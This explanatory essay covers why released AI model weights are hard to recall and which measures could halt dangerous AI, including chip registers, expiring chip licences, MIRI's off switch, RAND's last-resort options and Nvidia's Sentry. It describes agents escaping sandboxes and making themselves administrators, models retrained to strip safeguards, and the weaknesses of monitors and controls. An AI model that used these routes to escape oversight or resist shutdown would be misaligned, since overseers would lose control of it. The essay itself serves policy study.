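Meta released the first LLaMA language model in February 2023, only to researchers it had approved. The full model was online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office. In the discussion under Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a reader pointed out that a link to the file had been in a proposed change on Meta's public code page for days. It was a magnet link, which lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there was no central site that Meta could ask to remove the file.

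Meta's agents sent a copyright complaint about LLaMA to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on March 20. GitHub (2023) acted against the parent repository and all its offshoots, 403 repositories in total. The complaint covered sites that helped people download the model as well as sites that hosted it, so 403 isn't the number of copies. In June, eleven weeks after the GitHub removal, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), the two senior members of a Senate subcommittee on technology, still regarded the model as out of Meta's control. They wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company was changing its practices in light of the model's "unrestrained availability".

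In the second case, a Microsoft team called WizardLM released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. The team explained on Hugging Face that it had accidentally missed a required test for toxic output and would re-release the model as soon as possible. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One user's copy of the larger version, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still receiving 9,808 downloads a month in July 2026.

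Microsoft withdrew another model in 2025, VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long recordings with up to four speakers. It released the model on August 25 and removed the code eleven days later, after finding that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In an earlier version of the notice, which survives in someone else's copy of the project, Microsoft described the removal as a suspension, but it seems to have become permanent. Microsoft also removed the weights of the largest version. A user's collection on Hugging Face, *vibevoice-models*, contains a copy of those weights that someone uploaded on September 4, the day before the withdrawal. Another user thanks the same uploader on their Hugging Face page and offers a duplicate of that copy.

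The September 4 uploader didn't need advance warning, because some people routinely save copies of new models. An account on Hugging Face called *backups* listed 15 models, including a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. (Parameters are the learned numbers in the weights.) In the account's description, its owner asks the site, "please don't delete this org, HF!"

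These cases are limited evidence about how well a determined recall would work. Meta tried to remove copies of LLaMA and failed, but there is no sign that Microsoft asked anyone to delete copies of WizardLM-2, and Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The fault in WizardLM-2 was a missing test, which would hardly justify police searches for copies. If a released model turned out to give reliable help with making a pathogen, governments and hosting companies would try much harder to remove it. They would remove more copies, but others would remain on private drives held by people they could not identify.

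### How far the remaining steps reach

Removing the files from hosting sites probably affects the most people for the least effort, because many users get their models from a few sites. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. When GitHub handled LLaMA, for example, a single complaint covered 403 repositories. The owner of the backups account evidently knows that it also depends on Hugging Face's tolerance.

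When one site removes a model, users can move it to another. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had saved image models deleted from another site, Civitai, and put them on Hugging Face. The models' pages did not name the people they depicted, so an ordinary search would not find them. The users who saved the models also built a website where anyone could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash and get a link to a surviving copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files have the same hash. A hosting site can also use hashes to find and block exact copies, but changing a single number in the weights gives the file a new hash and leaves the model's behaviour almost the same.

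A developer can also ask cloud companies to stop serving the model. This matters because many users have no suitable chips and rent access instead. But a company that hosts an open-weight model already has the file and may see no reason to give it up. The cloud company OctoAI had just begun to offer WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how it kept the model available and had a partner, Vijil, test it for toxicity. The model scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the model Microsoft had built it on. OctoAI had a product to sell, but the result suggests that the withdrawn model was less toxic than one that remained on sale.

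OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching cloud companies' catalogues for the name WizardLM would have missed it. Other hosts used the original name. OpenRouter's page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that customers could still buy the model's output in 2026 for 62 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that it ranked 240th on the service one week that year. A later copy of the page shows that no provider on OpenRouter has served the model since November 18, 2026, thirty-one months after Microsoft withdrew it. Providers probably stopped because too few customers still wanted it once better models existed. A dangerous model, however, would remain just as dangerous after better ones appeared.

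A developer can use licence terms to demand that copies of its model be removed, if it has kept the right to do so. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 8x22B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permanent and irrevocable rights to use and redistribute the work, so people who had downloaded it were free to keep it. Meta had kept more control over LLaMA, but a counter-notice published by GitHub denied that one of the repositories, llama-dl, infringed any copyright. Copyright may not cover weights at all, since a training program produces them rather than a person. Meta still demands removal. In 2026 a free-software project called Heretic received a legal notice on Meta's behalf and removed its versions of Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a report on a small website. Such a notice works on people who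 can be identified and reached and who have something to lose. It did not remove the copies that other people had already taken from Heretic.

Hosting sites do not always apply their terms evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that a Hugging Face co-founder had removed a model imitating the Chinese president's voice, while models imitating the American president's stayed up. Any recall that depends on a host's terms also depends on the host's judgement of which models break them.

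National bans would mostly affect businesses. When the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies objected, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model*. Their association argued that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading, and its founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". Both claims can be true if companies would obey the ban, which would reduce use, but criminals would ignore it. An app-store ban has even less effect on the weights, because it removes only an app, which usually sends its requests to the developer's own servers, and not the downloadable file.

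Finally, the developer can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Microsoft's later speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, is an approximate example. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft supplied the voices ready-made, and users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. In 2026, Microsoft's Hugging Face page showed 649,000 downloads for this model and 35,100 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the older VibeVoice, whose weights Microsoft had left up. A safer version can therefore attract most new users, though many people would have preferred Realtime anyway because it is smaller and faster. People who wanted to imitate a particular person's voice could still use copies of the old model.

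The holder can also undo a correction. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the software that logs requests to detect abuse. The VibeVoice collection on Hugging Face describes Microsoft's precautions, including such a log, as built into the weights. But weights are only numbers and can't record requests, so separate software has to keep the log.

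### Whether one server is enough

The main objection is that someone can have a model's weights without being able to use them heavily. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that releasing a model's weights does not spread its abilities on a large scale. Running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in big data centres, at a cost most people can't afford. A government that cannot find every copy of the weights may still be able to find the places where people could run thousands of instances. Most ordinary use goes through such places, which is why OpenRouter can show when the last provider on its service dropped WizardLM-2.

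Barnett replies that running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but the finished model can run on a few. He thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring. One such cluster may be enough to pose some of the dangers.

How much equipment a model needs depends mainly on its memory. If a model has P parameters and stores each one in b bits, its weights take up

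P × b / 8 bytes,

because a byte is eight bits. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights occupy 2,100 gigabytes (GB), which would fill 27 chips with 80 GB of memory apiece. Holders can reduce this by *quantising* the model, which means storing each number less precisely, usually at some cost in quality. At 4 bits each, the same weights take

1.05 trillion × 4 / 8 = 525 billion bytes,

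or 525 GB. A standard server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, so the whole model fits in one machine with 115 GB to spare. WizardLM-2 8x22B, with 141 billion parameters, needs only 70.5 GB at 4 bits and would just fit on one chip.

Besides the weights, the server has to hold the software's working data and, for each conversation or agent, a record of the text so far. This record grows with the text, and agents that work for hours produce a lot of it. Suppose the software takes 15 GB, leaving 100 GB for agents. If each agent needs 5 GB, the server can hold 20 at once. A holder who wants to run more must buy more chips, give each agent a shorter memory, or make the agents take turns.

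If the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had all run at once on this model, they would have needed 35 such servers, with 280 chips. Running a popular chatbot for millions of people would take many more. Buying or renting that much hardware leaves invoices and large electricity bills. So Kryś and colleagues are right about harms that depend on volume, such as flooding a country with personalised fraud or running a very large group of agents.

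Their argument is weaker for harms that need only a few good answers. A group that wants the design of a pathogen, or one way into a power company's network, may need a single correct result and be willing to wait for it. One server running for a year does as much work as 365 servers running for a day, and a small company or criminal group can afford one. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. A cloud company can close a customer's account if it learns what the customer is doing, but only the owner controls a server in their own basement.

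Barnett also worries about models that can do AI research, since their discoveries could make later models cheaper to train and run. Twenty such agents on one server would amount to a small research team working around the clock, though they would need other chips for large experiments. Kryś and colleagues allow an exception to their argument, because volunteers may one day be able to pool their computers to run a model with no central operator.

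The two positions are therefore compatible. Control over large data centres limits what people can do with a released model, and that may be enough for most of today's models. It gives much less protection against a model that one user could run on a single server to do catastrophic harm, and nobody can recall the weights if that danger is discovered after release.

### Weights shared with a few people, and stolen weights

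A developer may share a model's weights without making them public, for example by licensing them to a few large customers or lending them to a research group. The developer then knows who has the copies and can require their deletion in the contract. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread in such a case, but that verifying nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

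The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of k recipients independently has a probability p of letting a copy escape, the probability that at least one copy escapes is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent. With 1,000 recipients, a leak is practically certain. The 1 per cent is invented, and real recipients differ greatly in how careful they are, but the calculation helps explain why LLaMA did not stay among approved researchers. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help the developer identify the source of a leak, which might make people more careful, but it would not bring the leaked file back.

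A recipient who deletes every copy of the weights cannot prove it, because an inspector who sees an empty disk can't rule out a copy on another disk. The company that trained the model has the same difficulty, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and he is concerned mainly with governments that need to convince a rival they have destroyed a dangerous model. A private developer can often accept less certainty. For example, if a hospital signs a statement that it has deleted a model that gives wrong doses, the developer will usually believe it, since the hospital has no use for such a model.

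Someone who steals a model's weights is not bound by a contract with the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published ones, possibly without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing. The stolen model would also be one of the most capable, because companies keep their best models closed. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. Security varies widely between companies, and some of the needed improvements, such as protecting the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

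Unauthorised use of a closed model is much easier to stop than use of leaked weights, though people sometimes call it a leak too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that users had reached the model by guessing its location. They reportedly obtained access, which a developer can end by blocking the address or the accounts. If they had copied the weights, blocking them would not have stopped them from using the model.

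A developer may be able to recognise a stolen model if the thief offers it to the public. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then send the phrase to a suspicious service and, if it got that response, ask the host to shut the service down. But the developer can't test a model that the thief keeps on private machines. Banerjee worries more about governments than about less capable thieves, and a government that stole a model for its own hackers would have no reason to sell access to it.

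Because recall is so unreliable, the best time to act is before publication. Casper and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, discuss *staged release*, in which a developer first offers a model through its own service or to a small group, while it can still withdraw it, and publishes the weights only if no serious problems emerge. The developer can also filter the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. In some experiments, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but one attempt with gpt-oss did not succeed in this. Knowledge of hacking may be harder to remove, because defenders need much of it too.

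### What people gain when nobody has the switch

For many users, the lack of a central switch is a reason to choose open weights. A company running an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept using it when the June 2026 order took Fable 5 offline. It could also have ignored a retirement date like the one that ended ChatGPT subscribers' access to GPT-4o. Open weights make rollback easier for each holder, who can keep every old version and return to any of them without permission, and harder only for someone who wants all holders to roll back together.

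Hugging Face relied on this independence when it used GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* presents the episode as a lesson in ownership and control. The American restrictions under discussion might have made the investigation harder, because they were aimed at Chinese models such as GLM 5.2.

Governments have similar reasons. Hugging Face (2026) argues that open models let public institutions adapt a system to local data under their own laws, run it on domestic hardware, and depend less on foreign cloud companies. Its business depends on open models, but the June order gave foreign governments good reason to agree, because it singled out foreign nationals. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights allow groups without hundreds of millions of dollars to build on advanced models, for instance in languages that large companies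 neglect. Open weights also let users keep sensitive data on their own machines and let more outsiders look for faults. Casper and colleagues give the example of independent safety research on DeepSeek R1. Outside scrutiny matters for stopping a model because people have to find a fault before anyone can respond to it.

Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of recall depends on what the released model can do. Bengio and colleagues suggest that they may for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. For more capable models, they describe a test based on *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to that from models and other technologies already available. If an equally capable model is already public, another adds little risk. The test's weakness is that many releases can each add an acceptably small risk until the total is no longer acceptable.

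Open models are getting closer to the level at which this matters. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, and Casper and colleagues give a range of 6 to 12 months. Both estimates rest on general tests and on data from 2025 or earlier, so the gap in a particular skill such as hacking could be wider or narrower. If the gap in hacking is also about a year, an open model with the abilities of Mythos 5 could appear around the middle of 2027, a year after Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic would then have given defenders about a year to fix the flaws such a model can find by keeping Mythos 5 closed.

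## Stopping the chips and networks instead of the model

When nobody can list the copies of a model, a government can try to stop them by cutting off what they all need. Every copy needs advanced chips and electricity to run, and a network to act on the outside world. Most proposals focus on the chips, because a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from one of a few factories, while anyone can copy a file of weights at almost no cost. Policy researchers call this approach *compute governance*, since "compute" is the field's word for computing power.

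### Four properties of chips

The standard case for targeting chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few firms supply it. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. A seller can withhold a chip, unlike an idea that is already public. Inspectors can count chips and calculate their computing power. Most leading chips depend on three companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print their circuits.

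As of 2026, some of these properties look stronger than others. Detection works for large sites, but a single server looks like any other office equipment from outside, and one is enough to run about 20 agents on a very large open-weight model.

Excluding buyers has proved difficult. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name the company in the case. In September C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and other countries in the region. Buyers can also rent access to chips they are barred from importing. Under US rules in force since November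 19, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves a country barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*.

Export controls can slow a rival country down even if they leak, because smuggled chips cost more and arrive late. Leaks are a bigger problem for a shutdown. Smuggled chips are the least likely to be in anyone's records, so a copy of the model would be most likely to survive on them.

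Counting chips is easier than judging what they can do. Quantising lets a model run on fewer chips, and better software lets each chip do more work, so a fixed limit on the number of chips restricts less every year. The small number of suppliers has changed least since 2024. With so few suppliers, one company's decision can set conditions for data centres around the world, and few controls will be built into the chips unless Nvidia agrees.

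### A register of chips

A register would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The manufacturer would record the chip when it left the factory, later owners would report sales and moves, and inspectors would compare the entries with the machines.

Part of such a register now exists. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). A program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia's two newest generations of chips can also prove their identity cryptographically, according to an Italian news report (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

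The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its exchanges with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes t milliseconds to arrive, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most about

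100 × t kilometres

away. A reply within 0.8 milliseconds places the chip within 80 kilometres, or 50 miles, which is the accuracy that the Center for AI Safety, a supporter of mandatory location checks, gives for this method. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. A smuggler in Shenzhen could therefore not pass for a customer in Singapore, unless he had extracted the chip's secret key and put it on a machine there.

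TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as Barnett thinks one leading training run may need, but a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which should help find chips whose owners have secretly removed the software. It has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply.

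A register stops nothing by itself, but in an emergency the authorities could use it to identify which buildings to visit and which companies to call, and to estimate N, the number of places where copies could be running.

### Stopping a customer's job in the cloud

A cloud company can already end a *workload*, the job that a customer's rented machines are doing, by switching those machines off. Identifying the right workload is harder. On a service such as Bedrock, the company runs the model itself and knows which one it is. But a customer who rents bare machines and loads downloaded weights doesn't have to tell the company which model they are running.

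The host can still measure how much power the machines draw and how much data they exchange. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list this as one way to monitor AI work at a data centre, and they consider data-centre controls in general technically ready. These measurements may show that a customer is training a large model, because training makes the chips exchange data constantly. They are much less likely to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same design, since the two do almost the same arithmetic. A host that cannot tell them apart has to inspect customers' files or stop everyone whose jobs look similar.

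### Chips that need a renewed licence

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed a more far-reaching idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A chip would run only while it held a valid licence. A protected part of the chip would check the licensing authority's digital signature and count down the time or calculations the licence allowed. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another.

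To stop the chips, the authority would only have to refuse renewals. It wouldn't need to know where they were or send them any message, so this is the one mechanism here that could reach a server in somebody's basement. Its weakness is delay. Suppose each licence lasts L days and the expiry dates are evenly spread. If the authority stops issuing licences, the share of chips still running after t days is

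1 − t/L.

With 30-day licences, two-thirds of the chips are still running ten days after renewals stop. With one-day licences, they would all stop by the next day, but a day's failure at the licensing office would also stop the chips in every hospital and bank that uses them.

Chips of this kind do not exist as products, and Barnett and colleagues place hardware controls in their lowest category of readiness. Chips already sold would also lack the mechanism. If their 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030 is right, the chips of 2025 would by then supply only about 1 per cent of it. But that would still be a great many servers, and anyone planning to run a forbidden model would look for them.

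### Nvidia's position, and Sentry

Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that such a switch would be a permanent flaw, outside the owner's control, that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can only observe chips, not disable them. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the company designed it this way to head off fears of a manufacturer's kill switch.

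US legislators have taken a similar approach. Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote in a March 2026 letter that the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for export-controlled chips, while conceding that no tool is foolproof. The Center for AI Safety quotes the bill as saying that it may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism disables a chip outside a permitted area.

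The security objection is a good one, because an attacker could steal the authority's signing key to keep forbidden chips running, or block renewals to stop everyone else's. The objection is stronger against a remote off switch than against a licence that expires. An attacker who blocked renewals of 30-day licences would stop about a thirtieth of the chips each day, leaving time to repair the system, whereas one who captured a remote switch could stop them all at once. Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers will hesitate to buy chips that an American company or agency can turn off.

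In September 2026 Nvidia announced Sentry, which Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* compares to a safety net rather than a universal off switch. Sentry controls agents, not the AI chips. The agent runs inside OpenShell, software that blocks its access to files, networks and passwords unless the operator has allowed it. Sentry runs on a separate processor in the same system, examines traffic between agents, models and outside services, and cuts an agent off when it breaks the operator's rules. Nvidia says this takes milliseconds.

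The separation is useful. Sentry is designed to keep working even after an agent has escaped its sandbox or taken over the main computer, according to Hardwareluxx's German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*. OpenAI's responders lacked such a safeguard in July 2026, when agents had made themselves administrators. However, the operator writes the rules, and Sentry will let through any dangerous behaviour that the rules permit or that its monitoring fails to recognise. It also gives no power to outsiders, and someone who wants to run a downloaded model without limits will not install it.

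### Limits on large clusters

Governments could instead agree to limit large groups of connected chips and let inspectors verify compliance. They would choose a threshold and require every data centre above it to register. Inspectors would then count the chips there and check what kind of work they were used for. Governments could also cap the speed at which chips exchange data, which would hamper training far more than ordinary use.

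Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to setting such thresholds or inspecting data centres, but no states have agreed to any. An agreement would restrict large training runs and services with millions of users. Servers below the threshold would keep running, because they would be exempt by design.

| Mechanism | Single-site system | Multi-cloud service | Open-weight model | What else it would stop |
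|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Shows authorities where to go if the operator refuses to act | Shows which data centres could hold copies | Finds holders who use registered chips | Nothing directly |
| Cloud company stops a workload | Works only if the operator rents its machines | Ends the instances at each host that acts | Ends copies that hosts can identify on rented machines | Other work on the same machines |
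| Licence that expires | Stops the system even if the operator objects | Stops it at every host, after a delay | Reaches private servers, unless their chips are old or altered | All other work on the chips |
| Limit on clusters | Stops a large training run but not a small model | Reduces the number of instances | Limits mass use and leaves single servers running | Large scientific calculations on the same kind of chips |

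Because the licence stops the most, it also does the most damage to bystanders. An authority could reduce the damage by refusing licences only to chips it suspected, but it would then need to know which chips to suspect, and the licence would lose its advantage over a register.

### MIRI's off switch

MIRI wants governments to combine mechanisms like these into an *off switch*, its term for the ability to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Governments would build it in advance and decide later whether to use it. Barnett and colleagues divide the work it would have to restrict into training, further training of finished models, and *inference*, or running a model to get output. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, so the authorities have to restrict inference.

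They list 35 measures and grade each by technical readiness. Fifteen are high, meaning no technical hurdle remains. Twelve are medium, and eight are low, meaning they lack working prototypes or nobody has yet defined important parts of them. The ready measures include tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting down chip factories, limiting the release of open models and protecting whistleblowers. These mostly need legal powers and people to carry them out. The least ready include controls inside chips, monitoring software and restrictions on consumer computers, the measures most likely to reach an owner who does not cooperate. Hardware-based location checks were also in the lowest group in July 2025, but Nvidia's software has since moved them forward.

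*Last-minute Wake-up*, one of two plans of their own that Barnett and colleagues assess, assumes that leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They would first deal with the emergency, then set up a worldwide system for monitoring compute that would either switch chips off or allow only work that inspectors could verify. Governments would also ban some research into more efficient methods, because it would make the remaining chips steadily more useful.

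Under the other plan, a *Chip Production Moratorium*, the world's most advanced chip factories would stop making AI chips. Rivals could easily verify this with satellite pictures and measurements of electricity use, and Barnett and colleagues think a single state might be able to impose it as a last resort. They believe it could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. It would not shut down any running instances, so it could only help prevent future models.

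The most obvious objection is surveillance. The proposed measures include tracking where important researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring their computers, and espionage. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers, except where advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. Publishing a model's weights spreads it in this way, so the exemption would be most likely to lapse when an off switch is most needed. They admit that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but reply that regulating dangerous systems after release would be even more intrusive and might be impossible. That is a reason to act early, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the danger will come.

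A government that controlled an off switch could also use it to cut off a rival's industry or silence a service it disliked. The order of June 2026, which singled out foreign nationals, is a mild example of what worries other countries. Barnett and colleagues count extreme concentration of power among the risks a halt should prevent, but letting one state order a halt would add to that risk. Requiring several states to approve each use would make abuse harder, but it would also let any one of them block an urgently needed shutdown.

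Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examine rely on measures in the lowest category of readiness, and all need substantial control over compute, which the smuggling cases show governments do not yet have. States would also have to trust that their rivals had no secret clusters. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 plan by Hendrycks and colleagues that MIRI's researchers include in their comparison, relies less on trust, because states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. This would not require a treaty, but a state that misjudged a rival's project could start a war over it.

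### Training and running models on many small machines

Limits on clusters depend on serious AI work needing many chips in one place. Training usually does, because the chips have to combine their results after every step, and connections between buildings are much slower than connections inside one. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes and continue. In a test with eight groups and a small model, this worked as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data.

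The company Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Its 2025 successor, INTELLECT-2, had 32 billion parameters, but the scattered machines gave further training to a model that someone else had built.

People can also spread a finished model over many machines. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. In 2022 a project called Petals ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, in this way on ordinary graphics cards connected over the internet. It produced about one token a second. Most of the time goes on waiting for the network. If each token has to pass through m machines and each hop takes h seconds, it needs at least

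m × h seconds.

With 20 machines and hops of 0.05 seconds, a token takes one second and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes nearly 17 minutes. The machines can work on several answers at once, which can raise their total output, but an agent that has to wait for each answer before its next step will be slow.

These methods give inspectors no large building to find. Each machine can be below any threshold, the gaming cards among them are unregistered, and the rest keep running when one owner drops out. For someone who only wants to run a dangerous model, however, a single server is faster and simpler than 20 home computers and leaves less traffic to trace. Spreading a model out is more useful to people who cannot get AI chips at all. Decentralised training is the greater threat to an agreement between states, because it could let a group divide a forbidden training run among sites that each look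 permissible. Demonstrations on models with tens of billions of parameters do not show that this would work for a leading model, but they make it risky to rely on building size to detect training.

### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer of RAND (2025) examines what options would remain if all of this failed. He assumes an AI that has spread across the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the US government. He considers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. This excludes cutting the power to data centres, although he thinks that would probably be better wherever the authorities know which ones to target.

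The most violent option is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*. A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces a pulse that causes surges of voltage in wires on the ground. Vermeer takes a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, so an antenna one centimetre long would receive

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, leaving 50 volts in the same antenna, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded by their construction. A bigger bomb does not help much, because the field stops growing above a certain yield.

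The pulse is also strong over only a limited area. One explosion produces a field above 75 per cent of its peak across roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

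The plan would make sense only if the pulse disabled the electronics, the country had enough suitable weapons, the attack harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, and other nuclear powers did not retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all four conditions could hold. The last is especially doubtful because the attack would look to those powers exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

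The second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI could not spread further or coordinate. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- Networks use the border gateway protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would have to control nearly all of those networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
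- The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are based in the United States, so this is the easier target. Other computers keep copies of the records, however, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names.
- Crews could disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

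None of these measures would destroy a single copy. At best, they would contain the AI while people tried to remove it by other means, and those people would have to organise the work without the internet. The measures would also disrupt payments, public safety services and industrial controls.

The third option is to use other software against the AI. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them and he calls them highly speculative. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to have a chance of winning, and it could then escape control too. But its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it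 had broken into.

Vermeer suggests using the three in sequence, starting with the hunter software, then shutting down the internet, and using the pulse only if everything else fails. The order matters because the software needs the network to reach its targets.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters even more if there is no good remedy. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers such planning. Vermeer's analysis supports the first conclusion for measures that one country takes alone and in a hurry. He did not examine many countries acting together against power supplies and data centres, so his analysis doesn't show that this would also fail.

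### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, treats these as separate categories because they call for different preparations. An extremely costly incident needs a plan for stopping the system and recovering afterwards. No such plan can work if regaining control is impossible, so the only useful measures are those taken beforehand to ensure that control could be regained, even if doing so would be extremely costly.

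Engineers could do this by relying on physical and mathematical limits that greater intelligence does not remove. Gruetzemacher's examples include physical controls for quickly shutting down energy infrastructure, and autonomous machines whose hardware requires cryptographic permission before they act. Reserves of food and medicine also help, because officials will be more willing to order a severe shutdown if they expect the public to survive it.

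He further divides extremely damaging incidents into *adversarial* ones, in which an AI deliberately resists control, and *accidental* ones, in which people lose control for some other reason, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow. For accidents, he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like the halts in stock trading when prices fall sharply. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. For adversarial incidents, he recommends steps of increasing severity, each authorised at a higher level than the last and kept in place until the authorities have verified that the threat is gone.

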